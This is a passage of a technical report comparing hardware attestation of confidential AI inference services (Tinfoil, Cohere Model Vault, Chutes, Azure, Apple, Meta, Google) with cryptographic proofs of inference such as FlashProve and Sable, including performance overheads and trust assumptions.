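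The two studies report different fixed delays for a small copy. Yin and Wang estimate 330 microseconds, although 32-byte copies took about 40 microseconds each in their own test. The B200 study measured 3 to 6 microseconds to set up the encryption alone. The difference probably depends on what else the software does for each copy, such as reserving memory.

NVLink encryption also slows communication between GPUs. On four B200s, direct copies between GPUs slowed by 11 to 18 percent. Combining results from all four GPUs, which tensor parallelism does constantly, slowed from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16 percent, though the study reports 10 percent.

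### Measured speeds on Blackwell

The B200 study ran each test with and without confidential mode on the same machine, which had Intel TDX and eight GPUs. It used SGLang, another common inference server. The patched version of SGLang copies tokens back to the CPU without delaying the next step.

| Model and software | GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 34 to 39% |
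| Nemotron 3 Super 120B, which can't overlap steps anyway | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, short answers | 1 | less than 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% |

The MiniMax results are for 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the encrypted traffic and still gave 94 percent of the throughput.

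The slowdown was much smaller with longer answers. On eight GPUs, MiniMax lost 14.4 percent of its speed with 256-token answers and 1.1 percent with 2,048-token answers, though single runs varied by about two percentage points. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

The effect of prompt length depends on how the operator splits the model. When two GPUs shared the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, MiniMax's speed loss rose from 9.0 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token prompts. A larger Qwen model that didn't split this calculation saw its loss fall from 11.1 to 1.9 percent. The models and the number of GPUs also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it supports the study's advice to avoid splitting calculations this way, known as tensor parallelism,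 unless necessary.

Yin and Wang found larger losses with vLLM on a single B300. They also tested confidential mode with overlapping turned off, which takes one change to the start command.

| Workload | Ordinary mode | Confidential, default | Confidential, overlap off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.6-35B, mixture of experts | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | 4,296 tokens/s |
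| Qwen2.5-3B, wait for the first token when the cache must return to the GPU | 405 ms | 935 ms | 413 ms |

The team puts the remaining loss in confidential mode at about 1 percent for the 27B model and 5 percent for the mixture-of-experts model, relative to an ordinary server that also has overlapping turned off. Relative to the ordinary servers in the table, the losses are 9 and 19 percent. A longer patch did better at 512 simultaneous requests, reaching 5,518 tokens per second against 6,020 in ordinary mode. That is 92 percent of ordinary speed and closes about half the gap, not up to 92 percent of the gap as the abstract claims. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

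Confidential mode causes little slowdown under light use. When requests for GPT-OSS-120B arrived at a limited rate, it reduced throughput by only 1.1 percent. The slowdown is greater on faster GPUs, because the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. The same vLLM workload ran about 10 percent slower on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent slower on a B300.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test of Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with Intel TDX and a patched SGLang. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent (4.9 on average) with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent (2.8 on average) with 8,192-token prompts. Buyers can therefore expect somewhat less than the "up to 98%" of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises.

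As with any change to the measured software, users need new reference values before they can accept a server with these fixes.

None of the three tests includes the time attestation takes. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, and doesn't delay individual requests. A client that checks a fresh report for every connection, as channel binding requires, would wait longer to connect.

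## What do commercial confidential inference services attest?

A provider can use attestation to support the claim that nobody outside the confidential VM can read the prompts and answers (privacy), and the claim that the answers come from particular weights (model identity). Most services advertise only the privacy claim. Tinfoil advertises both, and wrote in an article last updated in June 2026 that it hadn't seen any other inference provider offer this guarantee about the weights.

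A provider's confidentiality claim can be true while its model-identity claim is false. Suppose a provider adds the quantized copy, 21fa, to its own list of approved configurations and signs the new list. Its servers are genuine confidential VMs, run approved software and keep every prompt secret. A client that checks only whether the configuration is on the list accepts them. For a model-identity claim, the client must accept only one weights hash, and someone other than the provider must be able to confirm it.

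The first table compares what seven services put into their attestation.

| Service | What it measures | Are the weights covered? | Is the code public and rebuildable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | firmware, kernel, startup files, settings | yes, by a root hash | yes, according to Tinfoil |
| Cohere Model Vault | firmware, kernel, system disk, container policy, GPU firmware | yes, according to Cohere, but it lists no separate hash | yes, according to Cohere, except some platform firmware |
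| Chutes | firmware, kernel, startup files, GPU firmware | not stated | public, not yet rebuildable |
| Azure confidential inferencing | the VM and its containers | the policy names the model version | not stated |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | system software | not stated | Apple publishes software images and part of the source |
| Meta Private Processing | the VM's software | not stated | not stated; Trail of Bits audited it |
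| Google Private AI Compute | server software | not stated | not stated |

The second table shows who does the checking, and who could open the servers.

| Service | Who runs the verifier? | Does the client check each connection? | Who owns the servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | the user's client software | yes | not stated |
| Cohere, on AMD | a proxy on the customer's computer, with NVIDIA for the GPU | yes, once per session | Microsoft |
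| Cohere, on Intel | Intel; the proxy checks Intel's token | yes, once per session | not stated |
| Chutes | Chutes; users can also request the evidence | no finished tool | independent operators |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Microsoft's key service | the client checks the key's origin | Microsoft |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | the user's device | yes | Apple or Google |
| Meta Private Processing | the WhatsApp app | yes, for the front end | not stated |
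| Google Private AI Compute | the user's device | yes, for the front end | Google |

### Tinfoil and Chutes

Tinfoil's client can verify the weights because the attested configuration contains their root hash. The client doesn't examine the GPU's report. According to Tinfoil, software in the confidential VM checks the GPU during startup and halts the startup if the check fails, so verifying the CPU report also indirectly verifies the GPU.

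The client first checks the orchestrator, a server that receives requests and passes them on. Tinfoil runs both the orchestrator and the inference servers in TEEs. As with Meta's orchestrator, the user relies on the orchestrator's measured code to choose a server with the right weights. The option to accept only one specific release and the freshness checks are both part of a version of the attestation system that Tinfoil still labels as beta.

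Companies with secret weights can also use the service. They build the disk image themselves, and its root hash appears in the report, so their users can see whether the weights have changed. To hide the weights from Tinfoil, a company can encrypt the disk and release the key only to a VM that has passed attestation.

Chutes has a harder problem with custody because it runs models on servers that belong to independent operators, whom it calls miners. *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* describes how Agar and his colleagues at Chutes tried to remove the miners' access. Each server runs as its own isolated cluster, so breaking into one doesn't open the others. A miner can't log in to a workload, and the VM starts only programs that Chutes has built and signed.

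A Chutes server has to pass attestation when it boots, when its owner adds it to the network, and for every workload it starts. At boot, a small measured program sends a TDX quote to Chutes. If Chutes accepts the measurements, it returns the passphrase for the encrypted system disk. Chutes publishes the measurements it accepts, and users can request live CPU and GPU evidence.

Agar argues that a TEE claim without open source code is still a "trust us" claim, because outsiders can't work out what the measurements should be. Chutes doesn't yet fully meet that standard itself. Its code is public, but its builds aren't yet reproducible, and the company is still working on verification tools for users. It also plans to measure the programs that start inside the VM. For now, the attestation report identifies boot software that requires later programs to be signed. Agar doesn't say whether anything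 measures the weights.

Agar also writes that miners can't access user data because the hardware enforces isolation. But a miner who used an interposer to steal the signing key from their own server could send Chutes a forged quote and receive the disk's passphrase. Agar mentions physical interposers only when discussing NVLink traffic, and notes that NVIDIA considers them out of scope there.

### One request through Cohere's Model Vault

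Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, gives each Model Vault customer dedicated servers. It launched an encrypted version of the service on September 16, 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Every model on offer runs on a single H100 (Cohere, *Supported Models*), so Cohere avoids the difficulties of attesting a group of GPUs. The models include Cohere's own for search, coding and speech recognition, and open models such as Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

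The service uses Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), an internet standard that encrypts each request separately so that the servers along the way can forward it without reading it. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two versions of the check. On a server with Intel TDX, a request goes through these steps:

1. The confidential VM starts and generates an OHTTP key pair. The private key stays in the VM's protected memory.
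2. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, sends the VM a nonce. The VM returns evidence about its CPU and GPU, with the public key tied to the CPU report through the report data.
3. Intel Trust Authority compares the evidence with a policy that Cohere has registered, which lists the expected measurements. NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. If everything matches, Intel signs a token that is valid for a few minutes. If not, it issues none.
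4. The customer's application sends its prompt to a proxy, a program from Cohere that runs on the customer's own computer. The proxy fetches the vault's public key and the token.
5. The proxy checks Intel's signature, the expiry time and the policy result, and confirms that the public key belongs to the attested VM. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the public key. The load balancer can read the model's name, which it needs for routing, but it can't read the prompt.
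7. The VM decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The proxy decrypts the answer and hands it to the application.

This is the passport model from the RATS document. On AMD servers, Cohere uses the background-check model instead. The proxy sends its own nonce, receives the raw evidence and evaluates it on the customer's computer, using an outside service only for the GPU.

The difference affects how recent the evidence is. On the AMD route, the VM has to answer the proxy's own nonce each time the proxy fetches a key. On the Intel route, the proxy may accept a token that Intel issued minutes earlier. But the Intel token is more useful in a later dispute. Cohere explains that a third party can still check Intel's signature but can't verify the AMD result, because the proxy signs that result with its own temporary key.

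A customer on the Intel route has to trust Intel to run its verification service honestly. Intel also offers a service that returns SGX quotes as evidence that the programs that issued a token ran unmodified. The quotes could expose a dishonest administrator at Intel, but the customer would still rely on Intel's processors and signing keys.

A vault can have several servers, and any of them may need to decrypt a request. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how a VM shares its OHTTP keys only with other VMs that have passed attestation. The key therefore identifies a group of approved machines, not a single one. If one of eight servers leaked the shared key, anyone who obtained it could read requests meant for all eight until Cohere's software replaced the key.

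### What the customer sees

Customers see a green shield next to the model's name in the Model Vault app. Clicking it opens a list of results for the hardware, firmware, software and policy. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that this display is only informational, because nothing ties it to the customer's connection. The protection comes from the proxy, which works in the background.

The proxy runs the verification check at the start of each session and again whenever the encryption key changes, so many requests can depend on one check. Kerner found it unclear whether the check runs once at startup or on every request. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* says that customers who use a Python package instead of the proxy receive an attestation certificate with every response. The certificate identifies the environment that served the response, but Cohere doesn't describe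 it as a signature over the prompt and the answer, so a customer might not be able to use it to prove that a particular text came from that server.

Some of the choices Cohere makes for customers are worth checking. If Intel rates a server's firmware as "OutOfDate", Cohere treats this as a warning instead of a failure. It advises customers with sensitive workloads to review the relevant security advisories, but most probably won't. Cohere also supplies the proxy, and the sample command installs the newest version. An update could change what the proxy accepts, so Cohere recommends that customers choose a specific version in production. For demonstrations, Cohere can run the proxy itself, but the customer then has to trust Cohere with the prompts.

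### Which model is in the vault?

According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, any change to the vault's image, model or configuration changes the measurements, which would be enough to detect a swapped model. But the detailed list of measurements has no entry for the weights. On AMD servers, the virtual TPM's registers cover the kernel, the command line with the system disk's root hash, and a file with the container policy. On Intel servers, the last runtime register covers "workload-specific measurements"; Cohere's examples are the inference software and its configuration.

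Cohere doesn't explain whether the weights are on the measured disk or a measured program checks them as it loads them. To check whether a vault runs the published weights of GPT-OSS, a customer would have to work this out from the source code and then rebuild the image. For Cohere's own secret models, the customer could learn only whether the measurements had changed.

A policy match may show only that the server runs one of several approved models, because each policy release lists the measurements of every approved workload. A customer can look up the individual measurements to see which entry they belong to. On the AMD route, the proxy downloads new policy releases and installs them if they carry a valid signature from Cohere's release process. Cohere could therefore approve a different model and the proxy would accept it, although the release would appear in Sigstore's public log.

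It is unclear how much of the code outsiders can inspect. Cohere's documentation describes the vault image, the container policy and the inference workload as open source and reproducibly built, but Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere "plans" to open the full serving stack. The company may have released the rest since, or the two descriptions may cover different parts.

Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud companies is closed-source. The AMD servers run on Azure, so their measurements also depend on Microsoft's paravisor, and rebuilding Cohere's part doesn't verify the whole chain.

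### Azure, Apple, Meta and Google

Microsoft introduced Azure's confidential inferencing in 2024 with the speech recognition model Whisper. It uses a key service that runs in a TEE and releases decryption keys only to VMs that satisfy a public policy. The client encrypts its request with a key from this service and checks where the key came from, so it doesn't need an attestation report from each server. Because the policy can name the approved version of the model, this design could support a claim about which model is running, but the user still needs a way to connect that version with known weights.

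Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's own device. The device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google Cloud and NVIDIA GPUs, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists the five requirements that Apple kept:

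- Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical means, and not just company rules, enforce the protections.
- No privileged runtime access: administrators have no special way into a running server.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user's requests.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can check the software that handles users' data.

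Four of these concern privacy and how Apple enforces it. The fifth lets researchers inspect the software, but Apple doesn't promise users proof of which weights produced an answer. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google jointly built the service's models using technology from Gemini. Because the weights are secret, an attested hash could show only that they hadn't changed.

Apple continues to use its own servers alongside those at Google. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the new version was a preview and Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year. Apple and Google hadn't disclosed which of Google's regions the service uses.

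Meta's Private Processing gives WhatsApp users AI features such as message summaries. The app checks the front end's measurements against a list that a third party keeps. An audit by Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. The firm describes how Meta fixed the notable ones. SC Media reports that the relay weakness in attested TLS also affects Private Processing, and this weakness remained after the audit. Both findings concern message secrecy because that is what Meta promises.

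Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The user's device checks the attestation of a front-end server, which opens encrypted connections to other attested servers, including the TPU machines that run Gemini. The device doesn't receive a report with a hash of Gemini's weights. Users of Apple's, Meta's and Google's consumer services also depend on the provider for the verifier, the software on the phone that decides whether to trust the provider's servers.

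### Claims about physical protection

An October 2025 Ars Technica article by Goodin collected statements that suggest more physical protection than the chip makers offer. Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, and NVIDIA relies partly on physical controls at the data center. Some of the statements in the article are more misleading than others.

| Company | What it suggested | How the claim holds up |
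|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | its TEEs protect data from anyone with physical access to the server | too broad, since NVIDIA's own threat model excludes some physical attacks |
| Meta | TEEs protect against the infrastructure's owner and others with physical access | too broad for AMD's SEV-SNP, which Meta uses |
| Signal | SGX keeps encryption keys in the CPU, out of the server owner's reach | attackers have recovered other secrets from SGX without those keys |
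| Cloudflare | AMD's memory encryption protects data if someone steals a server | plausible if the server is off, but not for tapping a running one |
| Microsoft | TEEs protect data, with no mention of the exclusion | incomplete |
| Anthropic | a TEE "includes protections against physical attacks" | the quotation lacks its context |

Meta replied by citing WhatsApp's additional protections against impersonation. Goodin also pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested the AMD feature Cloudflare uses, although it has the same weakness of deterministic encryption.

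The criticism of Anthropic seems unfair. The quoted words appear in *Confidential Inference Systems*, the 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, as part of a list of conditions from a RAND report. RAND wants TEEs to meet these conditions before developers rely on them to protect the most dangerous models from theft by governments. The list contains no claim that existing products meet the conditions.

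Companies have continued to make similar statements since. At the launch of the encrypted Model Vault, Cohere's director of serving inference told Kerner that "no one, including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator" could see customer data. Cohere's security documentation is more careful and lists attacks that need "deep physical access" as a remaining risk. Its examples are power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive probing of the chip, which sound like work for a specialized laboratory, whereas a memory interposer costs less than $1,000 and leaves the chip intact.

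### Anthropic's design and the main APIs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reference design for confidential inference, not a service that customers can use. The design has three parts: a service that runs the model, a procedure for preparing the weights, and a secure environment for building the software.

The program in the TEE is a general loader that contains no model. The developer encrypts the weights so that the cloud company can store them but not read them. When the loader starts, it sends an attestation report and a temporary public key to a key management system. That system checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key, and returns it. Only the attested loader can then decrypt the weights.

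The main question in this procedure is where to run the key management system. A cloud company's own system is the easiest to use, but an intruder who controls the developer's cloud account could change its rules and take the key. Running the system on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer must then build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. The third option is to run it inside the TEE, which the paper considers effectively necessary to meet RAND's two highest security levels.

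All parties also need assurance that the loader doesn't leak weights or prompts. The paper calls for source code that they can all audit, and for a way to confirm that the compiled program matches it. With reproducible builds, each party can compile the source and compare results. Without them, auditors could analyze the compiled program directly or use one that an independent party has built and checked. If the developer alone controls the build, the customer can't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts.

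This design protects secret weights well but gives the customer little information about them. According to the paper, the same loader can serve different models without changes, so a report that identifies only the loader would look the same for 7c41 and 21fa. To identify the model, the report would also have to cover the decrypted weights.

As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, appears to give customers of its main API a hardware report that identifies the model behind an answer. Developers who use these APIs still rely on the company to tell them which model they are using. Google's attested service is for its consumer products, and its double-blind evaluation with AVERI took place on a separate machine. Cohere comes closest among companies that train their own models, but it attests a dedicated product with models small enough for one GPU.

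## How does attestation compare with cryptographic proofs of inference?

An attestation report describes a machine, and the user has to infer from it which weights produced an answer. A proof of inference covers the answer itself. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights W, a short string that fixes them in the way a root hash does. With each answer, it sends a file that proves

y = f(W, x)

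where x is the prompt, y is the answer and f is the calculation that the model performs. The user can check the file on an ordinary computer, without having the weights and without trusting any chip.

A cryptographic proof avoids several problems from earlier sections. Even if a server hashes weights 7c41 and then answers from weights 21fa, the operator can't prove that an answer came from 7c41 unless 7c41 would have given the same answer. The proof also doesn't depend on who owns the server or whether someone has opened it.

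### The parts of a proof

The newest systems work roughly like this:

1. **Commitment.** The operator encodes the weights with some redundancy, hashes the result into a tree and publishes the root.
2. **Trace.** The operator runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and commits to this record, the trace, in the same way.
3. **Circuit.** A public list of equations, called the circuit, defines how the numbers must be related. For example, one equation might require a certain entry to be the product of two others.
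4. **Random check.** The proof combines all the equations into one, using a random number r.
5. **Opening.** The operator reveals the committed data at a few random positions, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.

The random check makes it unnecessary for the user to go through the equations one by one. Let e₁ to eₙ be the errors in the n equations, which are all zero if the operator calculated correctly. In simplified form, the proof shows that

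e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If any error is nonzero, the sum can be zero for at most n − 1 values of r. For example, if the only error is e₃ = 5, the sum is 5r², which is zero only when r = 0. With a trillion equations and 2^124 possible values of r, a false trace would pass with probability below 10^−25.

The operator must not know r before committing to the trace, or it could choose errors that cancel out. It therefore calculates r from a hash of the commitment, so any change to the trace also changes r. Nobody has to send the operator a challenge, and anyone can check the proof years later.

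### Why language models are expensive to prove

Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, takes more than 100 million multiplications per pass, according to *NanoZK* (2026). Softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, is also difficult to prove because it uses exponentials, which a circuit of additions and multiplications can't express directly. Instead, provers look up the results in tables and prove that each lookup is correct.

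An ordinary server discards most of its intermediate numbers immediately, but a prover has to commit to them. For Sable, a prover from the company MoonMath.ai, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace and 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

For speed, provers also calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, which can make a false result look correct. With the prime 31, for instance, 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 4, so a circuit without safeguards would accept 4 as the product. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds limits that keep both sides of every equation below it. When Solberg removed one of these limits in a test, a proof containing a wrong intermediate result passed.

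### Current costs

In 2024, zkLLM took more than 13 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a much faster prototype, FlashProve, and demonstrated it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

The last column below divides each proving time by the number of parameters used per token and the number of tokens.

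| System | Prover's GPU | Tokens | Time | Seconds per billion parameters and 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| FlashProve | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |

Newer GPUs account for part of the improvement. The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a 1,024-token text but checks only the one token that follows it. At 9.3 seconds per text, proving a 300-token answer this way would take about 46 minutes of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer at once, but accepts tokens that weren't the model's first choice. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choice of tokens and the rule for when to stop.

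Proving an answer still takes far more GPU time than producing it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an ordinary server with eight H100s. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports almost the same range, 70 to 95. At Song's ratios, an operator that needs 100 GPUs to process its users' prompts would need 7,100 to 9,300 more to prove that work. The ratio would be lower for long answers, because a server takes longer to generate a token than to process one in the prompt.

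Proving an inference with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running it on Sable's own inference server, and about 90 times as long as running it on a fast conventional one. At public GPU prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are much smaller, at 18.8 MB. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cautions that a faster chip for one step of a proof may do little to speed up the whole proof, since the gain depends on that step's share of the total time and on how fast data can reach the chip.

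### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Servers usually run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order on a GPU depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU processes together, so the same weights and prompt can give slightly different numbers, and sometimes a different next token.

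A proof needs an f that always gives the same result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with one that calculates in integers, which changes the answers. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8 or 9.4 percent of positions, depending on the text. If the differences were independent, at the 6.8 percent rate the two versions would give the same 100-token answer with probability 0.932^100, or about 0.09 percent.

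The quality loss is much smaller than these figures suggest, since a different token is often just as good. Sable's integer model scored 81.8 percent on MMLU and 88.0 percent on a set of math problems, compared with 83.2 and 88.6 percent for the original. But the operator has to serve users the integer model. If it serves the floating-point model and proves the integer one, the proof is about an answer the user may never have received.

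Serving the integer model is practical. Solberg's server generated tokens slightly faster than a conventional 8-bit server for a single user and at 79 percent of its speed for 32 users, though it took 2.7 times as long to process their prompts.

If the weights are public, exact arithmetic also makes a proof less necessary. An auditor can run the integer model with the same prompt and random seed and check whether the two texts match exactly, using a small fraction of the computation a proof requires. Proofs are more useful for people who don't have the weights or the hardware to run them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes activation fingerprints alongside other replay methods. These fingerprints tolerate floating-point differences, but they also require the verifier to have the weights.

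### Proving a sample of the calculation

FlashProve-Next, which comes from an independent researcher despite its name, leaves the floating-point server unchanged. Software on the server records the numbers that pass between blocks of the calculation. Afterward, the operator commits to this record, and a hash selects some blocks at random. The proof recalculates each selected block from its recorded input and checks that the recorded output falls within a calculated rounding tolerance. Because each recalculation starts from recorded numbers, small differences don't build up from one block to the next.

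In exchange, the user gets a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the calculation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer without failing the check. Song argues that the check still catches common ways of cheating, because sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically every block wrong. Mixing two models token by token would require keeping both in memory and would save less than half the cost.

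A dishonest operator can keep changing its commitment until the hash happens to select only correct blocks, so the check needs enough samples to make success unlikely even after many attempts. If half of the calculation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability 0.5^105, or 2^−105. After 2^64 attempts, the probability of success is still only 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41. The full check takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the work, or 315 in total. Lowering the permitted share of wrong work from half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073, and the resources needed for the proof grow roughly in proportion.

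Proofs are still slow, even with sampling. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 570 seconds with 153 samples and an external random seed, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1 percent of answers, which would still roughly double the computing power a service needs. Recording the numbers slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1 to 13 percent. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the prototype proved only part of the calculation, with public weights. The rounding tolerances caused no false alarms in about 1.8 million correctly calculated blocks.

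### Proofs over secret weights

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the person who checks it. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and around 20,000 would be enough to reconstruct a secret model, so Solberg intends them for open weights.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) finds that a valid proof over secret weights doesn't guarantee that a model of the advertised size produced the answer. The proof ties the answer to whatever weights the company committed to, not to an outside reference. The finding doesn't apply to published weights, which anyone can examine.

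A measured hash has a similar limit. In the earlier audit example, the hash 93ad identified a secret file but didn't show how much of the file contributes to the answers. But attestation also identifies the program that uses the file. If that program is ordinary inference software that carries out every step, the company can't secretly skip part of the calculation, although it could still exaggerate how capable the model is. With either method, the user would learn more from a test score tied to the same weights than from the model's size.

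### Trust, cost and failure

| | Hardware attestation | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | the machine, its software and the weights it loaded | one answer to one prompt |
| What the user has to trust | chip makers, firmware, measured software and whoever holds the server | the mathematics, the circuit and the checking software |
| Extra computing | often a few percent | roughly 40 to 100 times the original work |
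| Hardware | processors with a confidential mode | no special security features |
| Prompts | can stay secret from the operator | the operator reads them |
| Secret weights | can stay secret even from the server's owner, barring physical attacks | stay secret from the user if the proof is zero-knowledge |
| Ordinary floating-point model | yes | no for FlashProve and Sable, within a tolerance for FlashProve-Next |
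| Typical failure | someone steals a signing key | the circuit or the checking software has an error |

Attestation is the only practical choice for routine traffic today, because cryptographic proofs require dozens of times as much computing, which hardly any service could afford. Attestation is also the only one of the two that can hide prompts from the operator. *NanoZK* points out that a provider who proves an answer cryptographically still sees the prompt in plain text.

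Proofs have an advantage when the operator owns the hardware. An operator with a stolen chip key can forge any attestation report without being detected. With a sound proof system, opening the server doesn't help the operator, because no secret inside it can make a false answer pass. Proofs could also cover accelerators that don't sign reports, such as Amazon's Trainium, but FlashProve-Next would first need new measurements of how those chips round numbers.

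A faulty proof system can fail without anyone noticing, just as attestation can when a key is stolen. Anyone who finds a missing limit in a circuit, like the one Solberg removed on purpose, could prove false statements that every user's software accepts. But outsiders can inspect a public circuit, and developers can correct it without replacing any chips. FlashProve's designers proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but they only tested the programs that carry it out, so a programming error could still undermine it.

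The user also has to know exactly what the proof shows. If the operator cut an answer short, FlashProve would accept it as a valid shorter answer. According to Song, FlashProve also doesn't cover hidden system prompts.

### A trusted CPU that checks an untrusted GPU

The two approaches can be combined. A CPU with a TEE can let an ordinary GPU do the heavy calculation and check the results with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose the TEE needs the product of two matrices:

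A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8]

Semicolons separate the rows. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the GPU returns C = [19 22; 43 51].

1. The TEE picks a random vector, r = (2, 5), which the GPU doesn't know.
2. It calculates Br = (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
3. It multiplies the result by A: A(Br) = (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336).
4. It calculates Cr = (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 51×5) = (148, 341).

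The second numbers differ, so the TEE rejects C. The correct product would have given (148, 336) both times.

The check never calculates AB. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, calculating AB in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes 50 million. The check can miss an error, for example one in the second column if r is (2, 0). If the TEE draws each entry of r from a million possible values, the probability of missing an error is at most one in a million. But the TEE must keep r secret from the GPU until the GPU returns C. If the GPU had access to r and r was (2, 5), it could return [48 48] as the second row, which also gives 336.

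Tramèr and Boneh used this check in Slalom, a 2018 system for image-recognition networks. The GPU multiplied the matrices, and the TEE checked the products and did the remaining steps. This works less well for language models. Attention produces tables whose size grows with the square of the prompt's length, and it takes time to move them between the GPU and the TEE and to calculate softmax on a CPU.

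*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) presents VeriAttn, which moves all attention calculations to the GPU and uses the TEE to verify them. Because rounded numbers don't match exactly, it uses separate checks for floating-point matrix products and for the exponentials in softmax. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on an Intel TDX machine. With 6,000-token prompts, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as with the older division of work between the TEE and GPU, and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as when the TEE did everything. zkLLM was two orders of magnitude slower.

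VeriAttn works with any GPU and removes NVIDIA's firmware and keys from the trusted computing base. But it isn't designed to keep prompts or weights secret from the GPU. The user still relies on the CPU's attestation report to know that the checks took place, so an operator who can forge that report can skip them.

An operator could also attest every connection and prove a random sample of answers chosen after delivery. If 2 percent of answers came from another model and differed from what the committed model would produce, proofs for 228 random answers would expose this with 99 percent probability. These proofs would cost about $15 at Sable's price. The sample could expose an operator using a forged attestation report, while attestation would protect the prompts as long as the hardware remained secure. The operator would have to serve a model whose answers it can prove, which for now means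 using an integer model or accepting the looser guarantee of FlashProve-Next.

### Does AI-found cryptanalysis threaten either method?

Both methods depend on cryptography, and AI has begun to find new attacks on it. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model produced in July. One is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks against a weakened form of the AES cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard requires.

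Neither result breaks attestation or the proof systems described here. Intel and AMD sign their attestation reports with ECDSA, which relies on a different mathematical problem from HAWK, and confidential VMs encrypt their data with full AES. FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions and don't need a signature scheme to prove that an answer is correct.

Other breakthroughs would affect the two methods differently. Someone with a large quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures, and so forge attestation reports, but no known quantum attack would break the hash functions in the same way. If someone found a practical way to build two files with the same hash, both methods would be weakened, because an operator could publish one model's hash or commitment and use it for another model.
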